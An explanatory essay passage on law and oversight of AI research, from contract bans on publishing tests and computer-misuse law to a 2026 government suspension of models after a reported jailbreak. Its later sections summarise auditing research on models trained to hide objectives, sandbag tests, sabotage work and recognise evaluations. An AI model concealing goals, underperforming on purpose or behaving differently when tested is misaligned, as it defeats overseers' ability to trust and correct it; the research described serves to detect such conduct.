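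Some software contracts also prohibit customers from publishing test results without the seller's permission, which lets the seller choose which results buyers see. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle later adopted this restriction, and other software companies copied it. It became known as a DeWitt clause.

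Courts and legislators have limited contract clauses that restrict what customers can publish about a product. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold antivirus software, from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or test results without its consent. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that bar individuals from publishing reviews or assessments of a product, with exceptions for trade secrets and some other material. The Act doesn't cover negotiated contracts between companies, so a bank that runs a proprietary model on its own network could still agree never to publish what it finds.

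Amazon's cloud terms are less restrictive. Customers may publish comparative tests if they supply enough detail for others to repeat them and allow Amazon to test their products in return. The first condition makes the results more reliable, but the second could discourage competitors from publishing.

### When breaking the rules becomes a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to get information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. For years, prosecutors and some courts read this to cover people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime.

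The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He had broken his department's rules, but the justices decided six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his login entitled him to search the database. They compared access to a gate that is either up or down. If the gate is up, going through it with a bad motive doesn't violate this law.

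Someone with a valid account who sends a jailbreak prompt seems to be on the safe side of that line, because she uses an input box open to every customer, even if the company dislikes what she types. Her position is less clear if the prompt gets an AI agent to open another customer's files. The justices also left undecided whether only technical barriers can limit access, or whether a contract can too.

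A ban increases a researcher's legal risk. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit decided that the company Power Ventures had broken the computer-misuse law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop and tried to block it. A researcher who opens a new account after a similar warning might therefore face a claim under that law, even though the Copyright Office doesn't think she has broken a digital lock. Companies can bring such claims themselves if they have lost at least $5,000.

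In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, if the researcher uses the findings mainly to make products or their users safer. It does not protect someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner. The department also told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, such as by using a false name.

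The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and a later administration can withdraw it. Its definition of research may also exclude some AI tests. A prompt that makes an agent leak passwords exposes a security flaw, but a set of prompts showing that a model rates job applicants differently by race may not. The Justice Department told the Copyright Office in 2024 that research on harmful AI outputs deserved similar protection, but its comment concerned section 1201 and didn't change the policy on prosecutions.

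### Protecting good-faith researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow accepted rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it, and not to close their accounts for doing the research. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They argued that the first promise would achieve little without the second, and the Register of Copyrights quoted that point as a reason an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't help.

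OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had already made versions of the first promise to people who report security flaws, though Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. These promises mainly covered weaknesses in the companies' software. OpenAI's reward scheme for security reports, for instance, excluded its models' responses to prompts. A researcher who found a way into a customer's account therefore had clearer protection than one who got a model to give instructions for making a poison.

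HackerOne tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. But adoption is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline.

In 2025 Longpre and colleagues returned to the subject with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which opens with a case from 2023. Researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, and it eventually began to reproduce its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The paper proposes a standard form for reporting such flaws, company reporting programmes that cover harmful behaviour and protect the reporter, and a central body to pass reports on. The central body would help because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's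 model often works on others, and the finder may not know whom to warn or whether every company will welcome the report.

Developers object that attackers would pose as researchers. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can easily claim to be testing safeguards, and the prompts may look identical. Legitimate security work can also look like an attack, and closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate a real break-in. Companies also have to watch for rivals trying to copy their models. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. A promise never to ban anyone who claims to be doing research would have made those accounts harder to close.

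This objection is serious for the second promise but weak for the first. A promise not to sue depends on what the person did, which the company can examine afterwards. An impostor who sells what he learned or uses it in an attack has broken the conditions and gets no protection. A lack of legal permission is also unlikely to stop criminals.

Protecting researchers' accounts from suspension is harder, because a company may have to act within minutes, before it knows who is sending the prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could give reasons for a suspension and hear appeals. Vetting would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them. With appeals, the company can suspend a suspicious account at once, and an honest researcher loses a few days of access if somebody answers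 promptly. But the company would be judging complaints about itself unless it let an outsider decide them.

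## Patents, secrecy orders and national-security classification

An inventor must give up secrecy to get a patent. The application must describe the invention fully enough for someone skilled in the field to make and use it. The US Patent and Trademark Office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, whether or not it later grants the patent. Pistono and Yampolskiy count patent law among the protections for a group building a malevolent AI in secret, but such a group would do better not to apply for a patent.

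An American applicant who isn't seeking patents abroad can ask the Patent Office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Even granted software patents rarely include the source code. In 1997 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled that an inventor normally needn't supply it, because a competent programmer could write it from a description of what the program does. A patent on New York's DNA program would therefore have explained the method without revealing the function the laboratory had left out of its own account.

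A company can patent one part of a product and keep the rest as a trade secret. Google has held an American patent since 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most language models. Anyone can read the patent, but it contains nothing about the data Google used to train its latest models.

### How a patent can block research

John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of its equipment. After he left, Duke kept using the equipment, and he sued for infringement. Duke relied on patent law's old exception for experimental use. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited that exception to acts done "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it teaches students and attracts grants, so even a non-profit laboratory can infringe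 a patent.

If a company patents a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a researcher can still read and criticise the patent and send prompts to the company's service. But if she trains a small model by the same method to see how the refusals fail, she may be infringing the patent in the United States. German and British law allow experiments on the patented invention itself.

Patents probably pose little risk to safety research, because patent owners have little to gain from suing a university over an experiment that earned nothing. They matter more to anyone who wants to build an open replacement for a closed product. Copyright doesn't stop a programmer from writing her own version of a program, but a patent can, even if she has never seen the original. Pistono and Yampolskiy could fairly have complained that patents hold back open alternatives, but their complaint was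 about hidden research.

### Why weaker software patents favour secrecy

Alice Corporation owned patents on using a computer as a go-between in financial deals, to reduce the risk that only one side pays. In 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously held these patents invalid. It treated the use of a go-between as an abstract idea, which nobody can patent, and ruled that running the idea on an ordinary computer did not make it patentable. Many software patents were open to the same challenge. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit extended the reasoning to AI, rejecting patents that applied standard machine learning to the scheduling of broadcasts and live events.

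A company that finds a better way to clean training data can patent the method or keep it as a trade secret. If it applies for a patent, its rivals will probably be able to read the method within 18 months, and a court may later invalidate the patent. Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce, because rivals train their models on private servers where the company can't see what methods they use. Secrecy avoids these problems. A rival might discover the same method and patent it, but since 2011 American law has let a company keep using a process that it was already using commercially at least a year before the rival applied.

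It is hard to say how much of the industry's secrecy comes from *Alice*, since infringers would be hard to catch anyway. The Patent Office has also become friendlier to AI inventions. In September 2025 one of its panels withdrew a rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its skill at old ones. If the courts accept that approach, more companies may patent their methods, and therefore publish them.

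### The Invention Secrecy Act

The government can stop a patent application from becoming public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other agencies designated by the president. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

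A secrecy order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. Orders in force during a war or a declared national emergency continue until some time after it ends. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage the order causes or for the government's own use of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. But the inventor has to prove what the invention would have earned without the order.

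The number of secrecy orders in force has risen slowly for years and passed 6,000 in 2022. Many cover inventions that the government paid for, while others apply to private inventors and universities. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one for a cipher device. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within a few months.

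Officials don't publish what secrecy orders cover, so outsiders can't tell whether any concern AI. A company that never applies for a patent can't receive one, so the orders mostly affect people who were willing to publish. A malevolent group also can't use an order to hide its work from the government, which reads the application before imposing secrecy.

### Classification and state secrets

Classification covers more than secrecy orders do, but the presidential order that has governed it since 2009 limits it to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can classify their own assessment of a private company's code, or work they paid the company to do, but they can't classify the code merely because it is dangerous. The order also forbids them to classify information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, although only someone with access to the information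 can tell whether they have.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about them no matter who worked it out. Some policymakers have suggested similar treatment for AI research, but a ban on publishing private work would have to survive the First Amendment. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It abandoned the case about six months later, after others had published much the same information.

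The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence in a lawsuit if its release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that the report would reveal secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading it. About half a century later, a daughter of one of the dead men obtained the report, which described poor maintenance and gave no details of the equipment. Another court declined to reopen the case, accepting that the report might have been sensitive when the government withheld it.

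No prominent AI case has yet depended on the state secrets privilege. One could easily arise if the government based a decision about a model on a classified test and the developer sued. Until 2026 the American government had no formal process for such tests.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, about AI models with strong hacking abilities. Several agencies were to develop classified tests within 60 days and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of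 the order authorised mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. A voluntary scheme would also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. Developers who do take part may learn little. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in WSGR Data Advisor (2026) that the government has to share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying. A company would have trouble contesting the NSA's decision without seeing the classified results.

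The White House also restricted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit in the Commerce Department that had been testing models before release and publishing some of its findings. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in July, but readers have less information about how the government rates the leading American models than they did in May.

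### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, in any country, from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

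Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood from conversations that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government has published nothing in reply, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew of something worse.

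The government never published its export-control letter to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the letter's likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off a whole product from all non-Americans worldwide. The Act also exempts most of these decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agency actions, so a company that sues must rely on narrower grounds, such as a breach of its constitutional rights.

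A second letter on 26 June restored access for certain trusted partners, and Commerce lifted the controls four days later. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, leaving the next company without guidance.

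On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that a scheme is voluntary in name only when a company has just seen a rival's products switched off. He also concedes that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Companies might have cooperated without the threat, but outsiders cannot tell how much choice OpenAI had.

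Pistono and Yampolskiy expected developers to use "national security" as an excuse for secrecy. In this episode, officials used it to keep their own reasons secret, and the public learned of the order because the developer announced it.

### The secret framework

The government finished its voluntary AI framework by the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a White House spokesperson defended the decision, saying officials would not share something with everybody just because it was unclassified. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor.

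The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request federal records, with nine exemptions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

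By mid-September the government had sent the group 132 pages, which by the account of the AI critic Gary Marcus revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to the most important documents, and according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* the administration declined to produce them despite an agreement the two sides had made that month. On 30 October the government sent a list of what it had found, and withheld all of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

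| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order dated 24 May, with discussion of its legal basis | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects properly classified information. The government told Protect Democracy that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Judges may read the documents in private, but they usually defer to officials about the danger. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, has restated that an agency can withhold information if it meets the criteria for classification and officials have properly classified it.

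Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company generally needs to show only that it keeps the information private, not that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Here the government argued that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists. A list of everyone with early access to a strong hacking model would also interest thieves. But without the names, nobody can check whether the government is giving early access to its political allies, which is one of Conner's worries.

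Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Exemption 5 covers the government's internal discussions and its lawyers' advice, and it fits the draft order much better than the finished framework. Courts have long refused to let agencies use Exemption 5 to hide "secret law", meaning settled rules they apply to the public. The government could answer that the framework isn't law because it is voluntary, or that it counts as a communication with the president, which can stay secret even in final form.

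The government has also shown the framework to private companies, which makes it harder to call the document internal. If the whole framework is classified, everyone who saw it should have had a security clearance. A judge would have to weigh these arguments, and no ruling on the October refusal has yet appeared.

### What is dangerous to publish

Publishing some test results would help attackers. If the NSA found that a model could break into a common type of power-station controller, criminals could learn from a public report which model to use and what to attack. Publishing a jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has blocked it. Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose. A developer who knew the questions could also teach a model to fail them. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the government's private files are a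 risk, because they hold sensitive details about many companies' models in one place.

None of these dangers applies to the basic rules of the process, such as which abilities trigger a review, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable, but notes that the government has handled other sensitive technologies more openly. For decades, it published export limits on encryption key length and computer speed, so companies could work out whether the rules covered them, although officials' methods for assessing the technology stayed classified.

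Published limits have a drawback, because companies design products to fit them. Export rules are why TEA1, the police radio cipher, had an effective key length of only 32 bits. If the limit is on hacking ability, though, a model that stays under it is roughly what the government wants. The larger worry is that a developer would make a model look weak on the test, and keeping the questions secret deals with much of that. Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a cipher should be secure even if everything except the key is public, would support publishing the limits and keeping only the questions secret.

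Secret rules also weaken the main benefit of testing, which is that somebody other than the developer vouches for the result. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide details that could help an attacker, but complains that outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether they are competent. A company whose model passes can't easily use the approval to reassure its customers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or reveal who took part. In September Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but the public learned nothing about the reviewers' findings.

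### Who can check the screeners

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who can read classified files, question officials and publish unclassified summaries. The one at Commerce could examine whether the letter of 12 June followed the department's procedures, and the NSA's could examine whether officials tested every company's models in the same way. They can't overturn a decision, and some department heads can stop an inquiry on security grounds if they inform Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. The White House has no inspector general, so none oversees the Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered Protect Democracy's request.

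Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, though their staff need one. Committees can hold closed hearings, subpoena documents and cut an agency's budget. The export control law also requires Commerce to give a relevant committee information gathered under that law if its chair or most senior minority member asks, so the minority party has some way to look into the June letters. That right does not cover the framework, which rests on an executive order. The majority party usually decides whether to hold hearings or issue subpoenas, and it may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. Committees also have few staff who could judge a hacking test, so they can more easily find out whether officials treated two companies differently than whether a benchmark measures what it should.

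Scientists with security clearances could rerun the benchmark's tests, look for tasks that a model might have seen in training, and tell officials where the threshold makes no sense. But the government chooses whom to clear and can withdraw a clearance, and cleared scientists must submit their writing for review before publishing it. Readers would get a verdict without the evidence, much as Brian Murgatroyd did when British government cryptographers told him that the odd table in TEA3 was harmless.

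Foreign governments could supply a second opinion that Washington doesn't control. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes research on frontier models, and Anthropic reports that the institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. It is uncertain whether this can continue. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing their models with other governments.

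## What outside examiners can find at each level of access

Anyone who examines a closed model for a government, a court or a customer can judge only what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides that access into four levels: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", which covers the company's data, code and records. To see how they differ, suppose a bank buys a model to approve loans, and an official suspects it treats people from one district unfairly.

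### From queries to company records

With black-box access, the official can send the model pairs of applications identical except for the address. If the answers differ, she has found unfair treatment without needing to know how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least this level of access, because the results show how the system really behaves.

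If an examiner tests *n* random applications and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, because a model with that rate would pass all *n* tests about 5% of the time. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could be 3 in 10,000. For a service that answers 100 million prompts a day, that would be 30,000 failures daily. The calculation also covers only the kinds of input the examiner sampled, so random testing would almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase.

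Some forms of black-box access are much better than what an ordinary customer gets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that filters and refusal training can hide what a model is able to do. The developer can switch off the filters, supply a version without refusal training, or show examiners the model's written reasoning.

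Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability behind each answer. The official might find that the model approves two matching applicants, but with a probability of 95% for one and 55% for the other, a difference she could not see from the answers alone. With a language model, an examiner would need about a hundred attempts on average to see an answer that has a 1% chance of appearing, but the probabilities can reveal it much sooner.

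Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning (further training on the examiner's own data) as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Fine-tuning can show whether a model still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide, which matters if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or if somebody might steal it.

White-box access means seeing the weights and everything the model computes. An examiner can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the answer, and use this to find an input that causes a failure. Researchers have used this method on open models to find prompts, some of them apparent gibberish, that also got past the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

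An examiner can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. But if no classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. The official examining the loan model could check whether it infers an applicant's district from other details when the address is missing.

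To find out why the model is unfair, she also needs the training data, which might show that the bank's own loan officers had refused people from the district for years. Researchers found hateful text and child abuse material in widely used public datasets, where others had overlooked it. Examiners can learn from internal test results what the company already knew and how it reacted. The company's staff and code can save them weeks of rebuilding tools. However, the company chooses which records to hand over, and they may be incomplete.

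In 2021 Google told the European Union, which was drafting its AI Act, that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about trained models, since the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned. But many of the better methods require the weights or the training data, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, calls access to these "currently highly limited".

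### A model trained to hide its goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic tested how much access matters by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. Companies often train language models with a reward model, an automated system that scores answers, and the language models learn to write whatever scores well. Marks's team invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and taught a version of Claude about them. They then trained it to exploit these biases even when this didn't help the user, and to conceal that it was doing so.

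VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the "blind auditing game" that followed. Four teams investigated the model over a few days without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, a connection that lets programs use it, and failed despite extensive efforts.

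One successful method was to make the model write the user's next message. The researchers had trained it to keep the secret only when it spoke as the assistant, and it sometimes revealed the secret when writing as the user. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns a person may be able to label. Some of these patterns were active when the model was considering its hidden objective, even in harmless conversations.

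Only one team was limited to query access, so its failure could partly reflect its members' skill or luck. The other three had weights and data together, so their success doesn't show which was more useful. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the people with AI agents that also had the weights and data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Searching the training data and looking inside the model were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed their agents on the same game, which probably inflates the scores.

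The training data may also have been unusually helpful, because the researchers had taught the quirks through documents that described them. A real model's training data is unlikely to describe the model's hidden aims so plainly.

### When looking inside helps less

White-box tools had more mixed results in later experiments. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which has public weights. Making the original model write as the user had revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of the assistant had done so in 11.4%. On the new model, both methods almost always failed. One internal pattern became active whenever the model used a quirk, but the researchers already knew what to look for and weren't sure the pattern would have led anyone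 else to the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests or false citations about AI safety. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The table gives some of the results.

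| What the agent could do | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have a helper model prompt it to continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have a helper model prompt it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have a helper model start its answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, and adjust its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were all black-box ones. The honesty adjustment, which needs access to the model's internals, made results worse because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. Other white-box tools helped with some models. The agent found one model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

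*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking. White-box tools worked better than asking the model for its secret, but starting the model's answer for it worked better still, with success rates above 90% in two of the settings tested.

These results don't show that a customer's account is enough. In an ordinary chat window, customers can't write the start of the model's answer or remove the format that marks who is speaking, so the developer would have to allow both. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often failed to use good evidence, so a skilled person might have done better. When one model was faking solutions to programming problems, for example, the internal tool pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions.

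Even the best tools helped little with models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then given the most effective training to deny it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded with those models in about 22% of runs, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than about two percentage points. Narrow training like this tends to leave clear traces inside a model, so a goal that developed gradually throughout training might be even harder to find.

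A model can also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests on purpose, and three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. The other team, of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. They could question the models and read their internal activity but not train them. They classified one of the five correctly and accused all three honest models of sandbagging.

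The examiners then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

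Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train away possible sandbagging before they test a model, without first trying to detect it. The sandbagging models in their study were ones the other team had trained to follow a fixed rule. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to restore to full performance.

Examiners do better when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, read the reports and some of the conversations and correctly identified all five models within the two hours allowed.

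Someone who received only the agent's summaries would have identified just one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the damning conversations with the other two, but when it averaged the scores, the many signs of milder misbehaviour obscured them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest case of a product that behaved differently under test. They met American limits on nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, when regulators tested them in the laboratory. Arvind Thiruvengadam and other engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two of the cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that their emissions were not as low as claimed.

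In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software that detected official tests. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports the findings that emissions on the road were up to 40 times the legal standard and that about 499,000 American cars had the software. *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (2019) reports that Volkswagen had sold about 11 million such cars worldwide, and that only a small number of managers and EPA officers knew about the manipulation before the agency went public.

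The road tests were black-box tests, and the engineers could see that something was wrong without any of Volkswagen's code. Access to the company's documents would not have helped much. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) explains that a manufacturer has to declare any device that weakens the emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen didn't mention in its applications that its software switched to a separate "road calibration" outside the test.

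The code showed how the cheating worked and how widely it was used. Buckleton and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Kirill Levchenko, of the University of California San Diego, and his team got copies of the software from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums. They had only binaries, which they took apart. The software compared how far the car had travelled since it started with the distance expected by then in an official test. If the two matched, the emission controls stayed fully on. The team then searched about 900 versions of the software and found a possible cheating device in more than 400, covering eight years. They also found a different device in a Fiat.

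A tester who can't get the code can make the test less predictable. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes driving a car through the standard European test cycle with small changes of speed, never more than 15 km/h from the official profile. One variation barely changed nitrogen oxide emissions, but another produced 3.24 times as much, an extra 404 milligrams per kilometre, so the method depends on the tester trying the right variation.

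### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test detector, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because many tests don't look like real requests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Their published tool also measures how easily models recognise each test, so that testers can replace the obvious ones.

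*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple detector given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use would pick the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even if a model's internal activity reflects the difference between tests and ordinary use, the model may not act on it. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often wrote that it thought it was being tested.

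Models don't always write such thoughts down. TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release and found that the model was aware of its situation in ways its answers often didn't show. Black-box examiners would have missed at least some of this, which is a good argument for white-box access. But the company's own staff made the finding, and outsiders have to rely on their account.

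If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves with customers. The equivalent of Thiruvengadam's road test would be to study real conversations. Anybody may drive a car on a public road and measure its exhaust, but records of real conversations belong to the company and contain customers' private information. Examiners can make their tests more realistic, but only the developer can let them compare the results with real use.

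### What more access costs

Thorough examination takes longer than developers usually allow. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Taylor's examiners each had the equivalent of 40 to 53 hours in the first phase of their game, which wasn't enough to sort five models on tests with clear right answers. A longer examination delays the release and takes up more of the developer's staff time. The developer may also change the model during those 20 days, leaving the examiners testing a version that won't be released.

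Skilled examiners are scarce too. Anthropic says recruiting enough experts to test its auditing methods reliably is "near-impossible", which is one reason it turned to AI agents. Agents are cheap to run in large numbers, but Treutlein's experiment needed a person to notice what the agent had found.

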